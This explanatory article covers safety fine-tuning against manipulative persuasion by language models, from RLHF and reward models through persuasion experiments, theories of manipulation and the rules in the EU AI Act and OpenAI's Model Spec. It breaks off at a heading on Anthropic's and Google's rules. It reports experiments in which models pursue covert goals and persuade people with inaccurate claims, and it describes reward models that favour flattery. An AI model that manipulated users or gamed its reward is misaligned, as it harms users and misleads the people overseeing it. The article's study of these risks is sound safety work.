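# Safety fine-tuning to reduce harmful persuasion by language models

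## What safety fine-tuning is and why it is applied to persuasion

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a language model to make its behaviour safer. Developers use it to stop models from helping with fraud or weapons, for example, and some now apply it to persuasion too. Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, and most of it is harmless. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for experiments at Google DeepMind. Developers who fine-tune against harmful persuasion want a model that declines to manipulate people and uses only fair means when it argues a case.

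### From predicting text to answering people

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pretraining and usually the largest, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, split into tokens that are each a word or a piece of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the actual next token. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text.

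Continuing a text is different from answering a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

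The prediction objective also does not distinguish texts by their purpose. The web contains propaganda, high-pressure sales scripts and scam letters as well as recipes. A model that predicts all of this well has learned how each kind is written, so it will continue a smear leaflet as readily as a recipe if someone supplies the opening lines. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper, from OpenAI, set out the method on which most later fine-tuning builds, which uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

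### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of prompts paired with replies the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such replies and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts.

To apply safety fine-tuning to persuasion, a developer adds requests for manipulation, paired with suitable replies, to the training examples. Suppose a user asks for a letter that will frighten a widowed father into signing over his house. The example reply might decline and offer help with an honest letter about the family's finances. After training on enough such examples, the model should reply similarly to similar requests, including ones that weren't in the examples.

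The method's weakness is that someone has to write a good reply for every example, and the model learns only to copy it, token by token. As Lambert points out, imitation gives the model one specific answer to learn but doesn't show it which answers to avoid. This matters for persuasion because a fair appeal and a manipulative one can share most of their words.

### Reinforcement learning and reward models

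In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot read and score every reply in a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which replies raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several replies to the same prompt, and trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

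A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and reply into a single number, the score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores of two replies with the choice that a rater would make between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If reply A, an honest appeal for a donation, scores 2 and reply B, which tries to shame the reader into giving, scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(-1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that raters will pick the honest appeal about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

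The scores come from training on the raters' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger change in the scores. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what raters like.

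Developers can then use the reward model to train the main model without further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 31,000 prompts. The main model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the main model's parameters to favour the higher-scoring replies. Lambert warns that the score is "at best a proxy" for what the developer wants. Optimising too hard for it can produce replies that score well without being any better, so developers also limit how far the model moves from its starting point. The score also reflects the raters' tastes, so if they like being flattered, flattery will score well.

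Raters preferred the largest of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. The models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when the prompt asked for maximum bias. Ouyang and colleagues had let the models comply with harmful or dishonest requests, and they acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation. Fine-tuning for helpfulness had therefore made harmful persuasion a little worse. Safety fine-tuning uses the same two tools with different examples and scores.

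### What fine-tuning changes, and what sits outside the model

Both tools change how likely a model is to give particular replies. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a modest shift at the start (towards "I can't help with that" and away from "Dear Dad") can change everything that follows. A manipulative letter that the model used to write on request may become very rare.

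Fine-tuning that makes manipulation rare does not necessarily make it impossible. Lambert describes a common view of fine-tuning as elicitation, in which the base model already has most of the ability and later training amplifies the useful part. He thinks this view holds mainly for lighter fine-tuning and fits less well now that developers use far more computing power on the later stages. Even where it does not hold, a drop in how often a model manipulates does not prove that it has lost the ability.

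This is one reason developers also put protections outside the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. Classifiers are separate models that scan requests and replies and block those that break a rule. Account enforcement means monitoring how customers use the service and cutting off those who abuse it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to align models with its content policies. It also lists safety filters and conditional system instructions as "out-of-model mitigations". After launch, both automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers had proposed similar measures, along with a limit on how fast each customer can generate text, which would make misinformation harder to produce in bulk.

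Such layering is usually called defence-in-depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails. The layers fail in different circumstances. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, its filters and account bans don't apply to the downloaded copies, which are protected only by their fine-tuning. A classifier is well suited to catching a request that names a banned use, but has more difficulty with a long, friendly conversation in which no single message looks wrong.

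### How persuasive current models are

Safety fine-tuning against harmful persuasion matters largely because language models are good persuaders. The best evidence for this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a preprint first posted in June 2026 with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

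In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, chatted by text with a persuader arguing for it, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and participants did not learn which. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. The median chat lasted 14 minutes.

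The researchers chose five groups of human opponents:

- laypeople recruited at random
- laypeople who had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament
- debaters from world championship level
- debaters of the same class after coaching
- professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them

The experts were less persuasive than the models, even though they could prepare their issues in advance and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000. Across the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by 13.9 points more than the control chat did. The debaters moved opinion 6.0 points less than the models, and the canvassers, in the third experiment, 5.9 points less. Coaching let the debaters practise against the model that had outperformed them and see the replies it would have generated at key moments, but they still moved opinion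 4.1 points less than the model.

Limiting the models to roughly human message length and speed did close the gap. Without these limits, a model sent messages of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limited model lost 4.2 points and drew level with the coached debaters. The advantage thus seems to lie mostly in how much information a model can put into a conversation.

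In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with either Claude Opus 4.6 (a model from Anthropic) or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Chats with the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per participant over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for chats with canvassers.

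Hackenburg and colleagues found that five to ten months after the policy chats, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a lasting effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a sustained chat with a stranger, and few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot. Canvassers who work on doorsteps may be more persuasive there than they were when typing.

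The experiments tested persuasion in general, and the models were told to persuade with information, so the results are evidence that models can persuade but not of how often they manipulate anyone. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which bears directly on safety training. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The researchers argue that if listeners cannot filter out falsehoods, accuracy will depend on how the people who build and deploy the models train, prompt and oversee them.

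There is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports that the main 2026 report found little sign so far that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale. It also reports that such content is hard to detect. The case for acting now rests more on what models can do in experiments than on measured harm.

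Cheap and capable advocacy from a language model could also help a small charity compete with a richer rival, and a model that argues with accurate facts could leave people better informed. A developer that trained its model to refuse all persuasion would prevent these benefits along with the harm.

### Two sources of harm

Harmful persuasion can arise in two ways that call for different training. In the first, a user asks a model for manipulative content aimed at people who never interact with the model, such as fake testimonials or messages meant to scare a particular group away from the polls. The developer wants the model to recognise the request and either decline it or offer an honest version. This is difficult because the purpose may not be clear from the request. A well-intentioned consultant and a fraudster can ask for the same fundraising letter in the same words.

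Alternatively, the model may manipulate the person it is talking to. For example, when someone asks for advice on a pension or a diet, it might press them towards one option by inventing urgency or misrepresenting the risks. The user has usually not asked for anything improper, so a model trained only to refuse bad requests could pass every refusal test and still do this. Training therefore also has to cover how the model answers ordinary questions. Google's safety framework for its most advanced models now includes a threshold for a model's capability to "systematically and substantially manipulate users in direct AI-human interactions".

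A model can manipulate its user because someone else instructed it to. A business that builds on a model writes the system prompt, which the user normally does not see, and can include a hidden goal in it. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments around this possibility. In one condition, the model received a covert goal and an instruction to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it received only the covert goal and was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Manipulation in the first condition shows obedience to a harmful instruction, which a developer can train the model to resist, while manipulation in the second is closer to the model's own tendency, because the instructions did not prescribe any tactics.

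Developers can also influence public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that control the most persuasive models could tilt the debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Fine-tuning is one way to carry out that decision, so whoever writes a rule against harmful persuasion also gains some power over public debate.

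## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A developer that wants its model to persuade only by fair means must define those means precisely enough for someone to judge a particular reply. Researchers at Google DeepMind have written definitions for this purpose, drawing on several decades of philosophy. Philosophers largely agree on the plainest cases of manipulation, such as Iago's scheming against Othello, but they still disagree about guilt, flattery and other everyday influences that can appear in a chatbot's replies.

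### Rational persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The term covers rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. They define a model's reply as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative reply is likely to have the same kinds of effect, but by misrepresenting information or by exploiting heuristics (mental shortcuts for deciding quickly) and the resulting biases. It must also be likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

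Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to persuade customers to pay more into a pension. If the chatbot explains the tax relief and charges accurately and lets the customer weigh them, it persuades rationally. If it says the offer closes on Friday when there is no deadline, it deceives the customer, which is a form of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. The chatbot can also manipulate without saying anything false, for instance by bringing every answer back to the customer's fear of ending up as poor as his father.

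Coercion changes a person's options. If the bank threatened to freeze the customer's current account unless he paid more, he could think clearly and still have to give in. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that coercion and rational persuasion are both open forms of influence, since the target usually knows they are happening.

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, like a pension form with the higher contribution already ticked. Susser and colleagues think a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in people's decision-making. A nutrition label doesn't meet that test because it is open and helps people think. Putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though the benefit may justify it. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as separate from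 manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues, however, include defaults and framing among the mechanisms a model can use to persuade, and regard some uses of them as manipulative.

Some defenders of nudges argue that every layout pushes people in some direction, so choosing one on purpose can't be manipulative. A surgeon, for example, has to give an operation's survival rate of 90% or its fatality rate of 10%, or at least put one figure first, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle answers that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door. A model that answers a medical question also has to put the odds in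 some order, and that order can help the patient understand or promote a result that somebody else wants.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Most philosophical theories explain manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Susser and colleagues hold a version of the first view. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, without the person knowing or being able to find out easily. This fits the common feeling of having been played, but it doesn't fit as well with nagging, peer pressure or an open guilt trip, which many people would call manipulative even though they aren't secret. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilting and tempting are usually failed attempts at covert manipulation. That seems doubtful for nagging, since a teenager who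 keeps asking for a new phone hides nothing and the tactic often works.

Philosophers who see manipulation as trickery say that the manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, attention fixed on something irrelevant, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement, is a clear example. Emotional blackmail is harder to explain as trickery, because a woman whose friend threatens to sulk unless she lends him money may understand the situation perfectly. It is easier to explain as pressure, since the friend makes refusing unpleasant, though not unpleasant enough to amount to coercion. But pressure doesn't explain quiet misdirection, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one of several forms of manipulation.

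Noggle himself proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, a view he also sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A tricked person adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and a pressured person acts against their better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition will work. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on how many typical features an influence has, such as exploiting a vulnerability or being hard to see through.

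The disagreement matters for writing training examples, because a set built only around hidden influence would leave out nagging and emotional blackmail. A model trained on it might avoid covert tricks but still wear people down. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is closest to trickery, because it centers on biases and misrepresentation. Their list of tactics is probably a better guide for training, since it also includes social pressure and threats, such as threatening to end the conversation unless the user complies.

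Software also raises the question of whether manipulation must be intended. Susser and colleagues require intent, and Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires only that the text be likely to work in a manipulative way. This suits language models better, since a developer can apply it without deciding whether a model intends anything. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever increase use of a website. It could end up with influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk's theory would cover this case, because he defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether an influence gives people good reasons. Others might blame the designers for not taking enough care.

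### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is the wrong that a method of influence does to a person's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation involves process harm and rational persuasion does not, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, rational persuasion would lead to outcome harm if a model used sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and that person then developed an eating disorder.

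Akbulut and colleagues add that outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or behaviour and the change is against their interest. A manipulative message that its reader ignores therefore causes only process harm, as does a manipulative push towards a pension that turns out to suit the customer.

Manipulation can be objectionable even when it benefits the target. Noggle imagines a man who manipulates a friend to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. Most people would probably excuse him but still think an honest way of helping would have been better. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it even when something else outweighs it.

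*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, regardless of the consequences. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choice of someone who probably knows their own situation with an outsider's, who probably lacks important information. A model advising a stranger after ten messages is usually in the outsider's position.

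*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online manipulation reduces autonomy has to test the claim. This is a good objection to the view that manipulation always takes autonomy away. It is weaker against Akbulut and colleagues, who say process harm lies partly in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning. It applies more strongly to El-Sayed and colleagues, because their definition requires that a reply be likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Most of the evidence they cite on manipulative strategies comes from the general psychology of influence, and less from studies of AI systems.

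### Which mechanisms carry the most risk

After a literature review and workshops with academics from several fields, El-Sayed and colleagues sorted the ways a model can persuade into six groups of psychological mechanisms. They ranked the groups by how likely each is to cause process harm.

| Risk | Mechanism | Examples | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Always circumvents rational decision-making |
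| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating | Bypassing reason is their main purpose |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | A human name, simulated feelings | Can create a false impression of a person, but is compatible with factual argument |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring the user | Supports honest and manipulative persuasion alike, and can suggest feelings the system lacks |
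| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, cherry-picking | Every conversation needs some structure, but some structures distract from the most relevant facts |
| Lower | Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Tailoring an argument does little damage to reasoning by itself |

Personalisation ranks lowest because a fair persuader also adapts to the listener. If the train is faster and cleaner, it makes sense to mention speed to a traveller in a hurry and emissions to one who worries about the climate. However, personalisation can make other mechanisms more effective. For example, a model that has learned that a user is prone to anxiety could frighten them more easily. The ranking also doesn't measure outcomes, since a traveller who cares about speed might choose a private jet despite its emissions.

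El-Sayed and colleagues call the order "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which mechanisms developers should tackle first. Some of the placements are debatable. Politeness and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) are in the same group, although sycophancy can leave someone with a false belief and politeness rarely does. Cherry-picking may also deserve a higher place, because current models seem to persuade largely by supplying information and so can influence people greatly by what they leave out.

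### When fear and guilt are fair

Appeals to emotion are not necessarily manipulative. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking work through emotion when they are shown to a smoker who already knows the risks, since that smoker learns nothing new from them. Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that neither these warnings nor moral appeals that invite people to imagine themselves on the receiving end of an action are obviously manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise accept that good reasoning takes account of relevant emotions.

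If some emotions are themselves reasons, a test is needed to identify them. The most usable one, from the theories of trickery, is whether the emotion fits the facts. A smoker's fear of lung cancer, for example, fits the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues apply much the same test when they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers. Checking each sentence for accuracy isn't enough, because a writer can exaggerate with true sentences alone, by repeating a minor danger or presenting isolated incidents as a trend.

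Susser and colleagues would accept a warning picture on a cigarette packet because it influences smokers openly. If only outcomes counted, whether the picture was acceptable would depend on who saw it, since one smoker might quit while another might become too frightened to see a doctor.

The definitions disagree more sharply about charity appeals that use guilt. A message might tell readers that a child will go without treatment because people like them looked away. On a trickery theory, whether this is manipulative depends on whether the guilt is deserved. A donor who never sent a promised gift has some reason to feel guilty, but a pensioner who gave last month has none. On a pressure theory, the message could manipulate both of them if it makes refusing painful enough. Susser and colleagues would say that it manipulates neither if both can see what it is trying to do. El-Sayed and colleagues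 list guilt appeals among the high-risk manipulative strategies, citing evidence that people comply more when they expect to feel guilty. A person labelling training data who applied that list literally would mark the message as manipulative for both readers.

Defining manipulation by its outcomes might understate how manipulative appeals to guilt are. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants' beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations containing appeals to guilt or fear. This correlation doesn't establish that the tactics are harmless or self-defeating, because a model may produce more guilt appeals when a listener is already resisting.

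Philosophers also disagree about when encouraging an emotion is manipulative. Some say it is when the persuader considers the emotion unwarranted, and others say it is when the emotion is in fact unwarranted. Trainers can't easily find out whether a model considers an emotion warranted, or whether it makes such judgements at all, so in practice they have to check whether the facts warrant the emotion.

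### One-sided arguments, flattery and context

A lawyer's written argument for a tenant leaves out most of what would help the landlord. Such cherry-picking is on El-Sayed and colleagues' list. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for fair persuasion in a democracy that would also rule out much ordinary advocacy if applied to courts, because they forbid appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. But the judge knows which side the lawyer represents and will hear from the other side, so the influence isn't hidden and is unlikely to mislead.

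The same document would be much worse as a reply to a tenant who had asked a chatbot for neutral advice on whether to sue. Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that exaggerating one option probably works best on people who expect objective advice. Omissions are also easy to overlook in testing, and they are not among the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues count in their experiments.

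A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user how perceptive he is whenever he seems about to leave. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) lists flattery and charm offensives as ordinary examples of manipulation. The trickery theories have some difficulty explaining why charm is manipulative, because the user may enjoy the praise without coming to believe anything false. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger if he stays because he believes the chatbot is fond of him. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that AI systems can't have emotions or bonds with people, so behaviour that seeks rapport always carries a risk of deception.

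Susser and colleagues would care most about whether the user can see what the compliments are for, and whether anyone intended them to keep him in the conversation. If manipulation is defined by its outcome, one compliment hardly matters, but a year of them might if he stops seeing his friends. Cohen counts much of what people do to smooth everyday social life as manipulation, but thinks most of it is innocent.

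These cases support the broader objection that no fixed line can work because it depends on context and culture. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that ideas of acceptable persuasion vary between audiences and change over time. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a particular relationship, and a lawyer and a judge have different terms from an adviser and a client, or two friends. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons of beliefs and actions. This is evidence that a conversation's effect varies by country, but it doesn't show that people in those countries would draw the moral line differently.

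The objection also has a political side. Sarah Skwire reviewed a book in which two economists called various sales practices manipulative, and she accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. A developer could make the same mistake by treating any choice its staff wouldn't make as a sign of manipulation.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature of an influence that troubles people and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is useful for labelling, because two people who disagree about what counts as "manipulative" may still agree that a reply contains an invented deadline. El-Sayed and colleagues claim that they can assess the likelihood of process harm without considering context, because damage to autonomy is inherent in the mechanism. This is convincing for gaslighting, which is hard to defend in almost any relationship,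 but much less so for flattery or one-sided argument. Their own account of rational persuasion also depends on the audience, since it excludes arguments in technical language that the listener can't understand. Anyone who labels such replies for training therefore needs to know who will read them and what that person asked for.

### What training can check

Suppose a user wants a message that will persuade his brother to burn down a failing restaurant for the insurance money. The message could be entirely accurate, including about the payout and the chance of getting caught, and it need not hide anything, play on a bias or pressure him. It would be harmful persuasion, but none of the process definitions would count it as manipulation. A developer therefore also needs rules about the ends a model will argue for. El-Sayed and colleagues present their work on process harm as a complement to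 such rules, which developers already had for subjects like self-harm.

Rules about ends work well when the harm is obvious from the request, as with arson, but less well when the outcome depends on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues give this as one reason to focus on process. They also argue that people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful. Finally, they argue that better methods of persuasion should prevent some bad outcomes, because people who can reason properly are more likely to choose well.

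A process definition is also easier to use in training. A person or a model judge can read a reply, spot an invented deadline and mark the reply down before the model is deployed. An outcome definition requires experiments to see how people react, and research ethics rule out causing serious harm in order to observe it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore regard the model's own behaviour as the main thing to evaluate before release.

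The researchers had hoped that a model's manipulative behaviour might also predict its effect on people, which would let developers estimate outcome harm from text alone. The results were mixed. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, but maligning other groups was associated with more, and a model told to use manipulative tactics was often no more effective than one without those instructions. A developer can therefore use rewards to train a model out of manipulative tactics and still not know how much its replies will sway people.

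Even process harm isn't always visible in a single reply. A judge needs the facts the model left out to recognise a misleading omission. It may need the whole conversation, and perhaps the system prompt, to recognise flattery that keeps a lonely user talking.

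## What laws and developers' rules forbid

Training has to satisfy both the law and the developer's own rules, which restrict persuasion on different grounds. The main European ban depends on harm, while developers' rules depend more on a message's tactics and audience.

### The European ban and its conditions

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban into conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

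- It uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially.
- It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It is reasonably likely to cause that person or someone else significant harm.

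The ban therefore requires both process harm and outcome harm. Suppose a bank's chatbot invents a Friday deadline for a pension offer, which persuades a customer who would otherwise have declined. The deadline is deceptive and changes his decision, but the ban probably doesn't apply if the pension costs little and suits most customers. It might apply if the chatbot was likely to push people into putting their rent money into the pension.

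The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret the ban. According to the law firm Wiggin, their examples of systems the ban could cover include chatbots that impersonate others. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions designed to be engaging without manipulative or deceptive practices, and systems that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices. The Act permits the subliminal systems because the likely result is harmless, though anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency would still object to them.

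Lawyers disagree about what the guidelines say on intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) concludes that, for purposefully manipulative techniques, either the provider or the business deploying the system must intend significant harm. DLA Piper concludes that no human needs to intend to deceive, as long as the system uses the techniques. Both readings could be right, since intending harm is different from intending to deceive, but the Act's wording makes a requirement of intended harm doubtful, because a distorting "effect" is enough. Language models may learn pressure tactics in training that nobody chose. If the ban requires intended harm, a company whose chatbot learned tactics this way would have a good defence.

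A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability. Arthur Cox gives the example of AI-powered toys designed to encourage risky behaviour in children.

The thresholds in Article 5 of the EU AI Act make its ban on manipulative AI much narrower than it sounds. The online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* points out that the phrase "banning manipulative AI" seems to cover most of the consumer internet. The EU left this ban in place when it amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force and expanded the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The two additions concern sexual imagery and apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

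The amendments did delay the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, which include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with manipulation on a larger scale. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories with the most capable models must assess and reduce four kinds of systemic risk, one of which is harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer can't meet this commitment by checking replies one at a time,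 because a message that has little effect on each reader may matter if it reaches millions. Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow the Code and set quite different limits.

### OpenAI's rules on politics and hidden agendas

Article 5 leaves the rules on most everyday persuasion to developers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each of its rules has a level of authority. Nobody can override a rule at the root level in a conversation, but users and businesses that build on the model can change many of the others.

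A root rule on political manipulation forbids the model from producing advice or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is general. If a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor, the model should decline and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. It should also decline to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain by stressing their economic anxieties.

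In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he is 41, has two young daughters, cares about AI policy, and is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him neutral information on his interests and the general case for the rival candidate, but should not tailor an argument to him. If it did, anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI also counts a flat refusal as a mistake.

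OpenAI's rule restricts targeting more than tactics. For example, it forbids a request for a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, even though the request specifies no manipulative tactic. A frightening leaflet for the whole country would not break the rule unless it exploited the characteristics of a particular group. By contrast, El-Sayed and colleagues ranked fearmongering among the riskiest mechanisms of persuasion and personalisation among the least risky. OpenAI describes its restriction as a cautious approach while models become more persuasive. The restriction also has a practical advantage for training, because users usually state the audience in their request, whereas judging whether a fear is exaggerated requires checking the facts.

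When the model speaks to users in its own voice, OpenAI forbids it to steer them towards its own agenda, including by manipulating them psychologically, concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints. Users can still ask for persuasion. For example, if a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the model to change his mind, it should give him a proper argument.

However, the agenda may belong to a business. OpenAI lets a business instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, even though the user may not know about the instruction. A business can also override the rule against lying. In one example, a company tells its bot to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and the bot should comply. OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies and lead to action against the business's account. Much of the protection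 against hidden instructions therefore depends on OpenAI enforcing its policies outside the model.

Some limits do bind businesses. OpenAI's "red-line" principles rule out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, though a trainer would still have to decide whether a hard sell for a pension counts as manipulation. Another root rule, added in October 2025, protects users' relationships with other people. If a user mentions feeling lonely, the model can be warm but shouldn't say how special he is or that it wishes it could hold him. This rule addresses companion chatbots that keep lonely users talking, and trainers can apply it without deciding whether each compliment is manipulative.

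OpenAI's usage policies, which bind customers, go further on politics by prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. A campaign worker could therefore get a speech for Candidate X from a model that was behaving as intended and still break the terms of service by using it. OpenAI gives a reason for such gaps when it discusses spam and scams, which it says are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because the violation lies in how people use the text afterwards.

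OpenAI has updated the specification twice since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe new guidance for teenagers, new guidance on false premises, and smaller edits, but mention no change to the rule on political manipulation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly. In *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's specification, but lower on avoiding political manipulation.

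### Anthropic's and Google's rules

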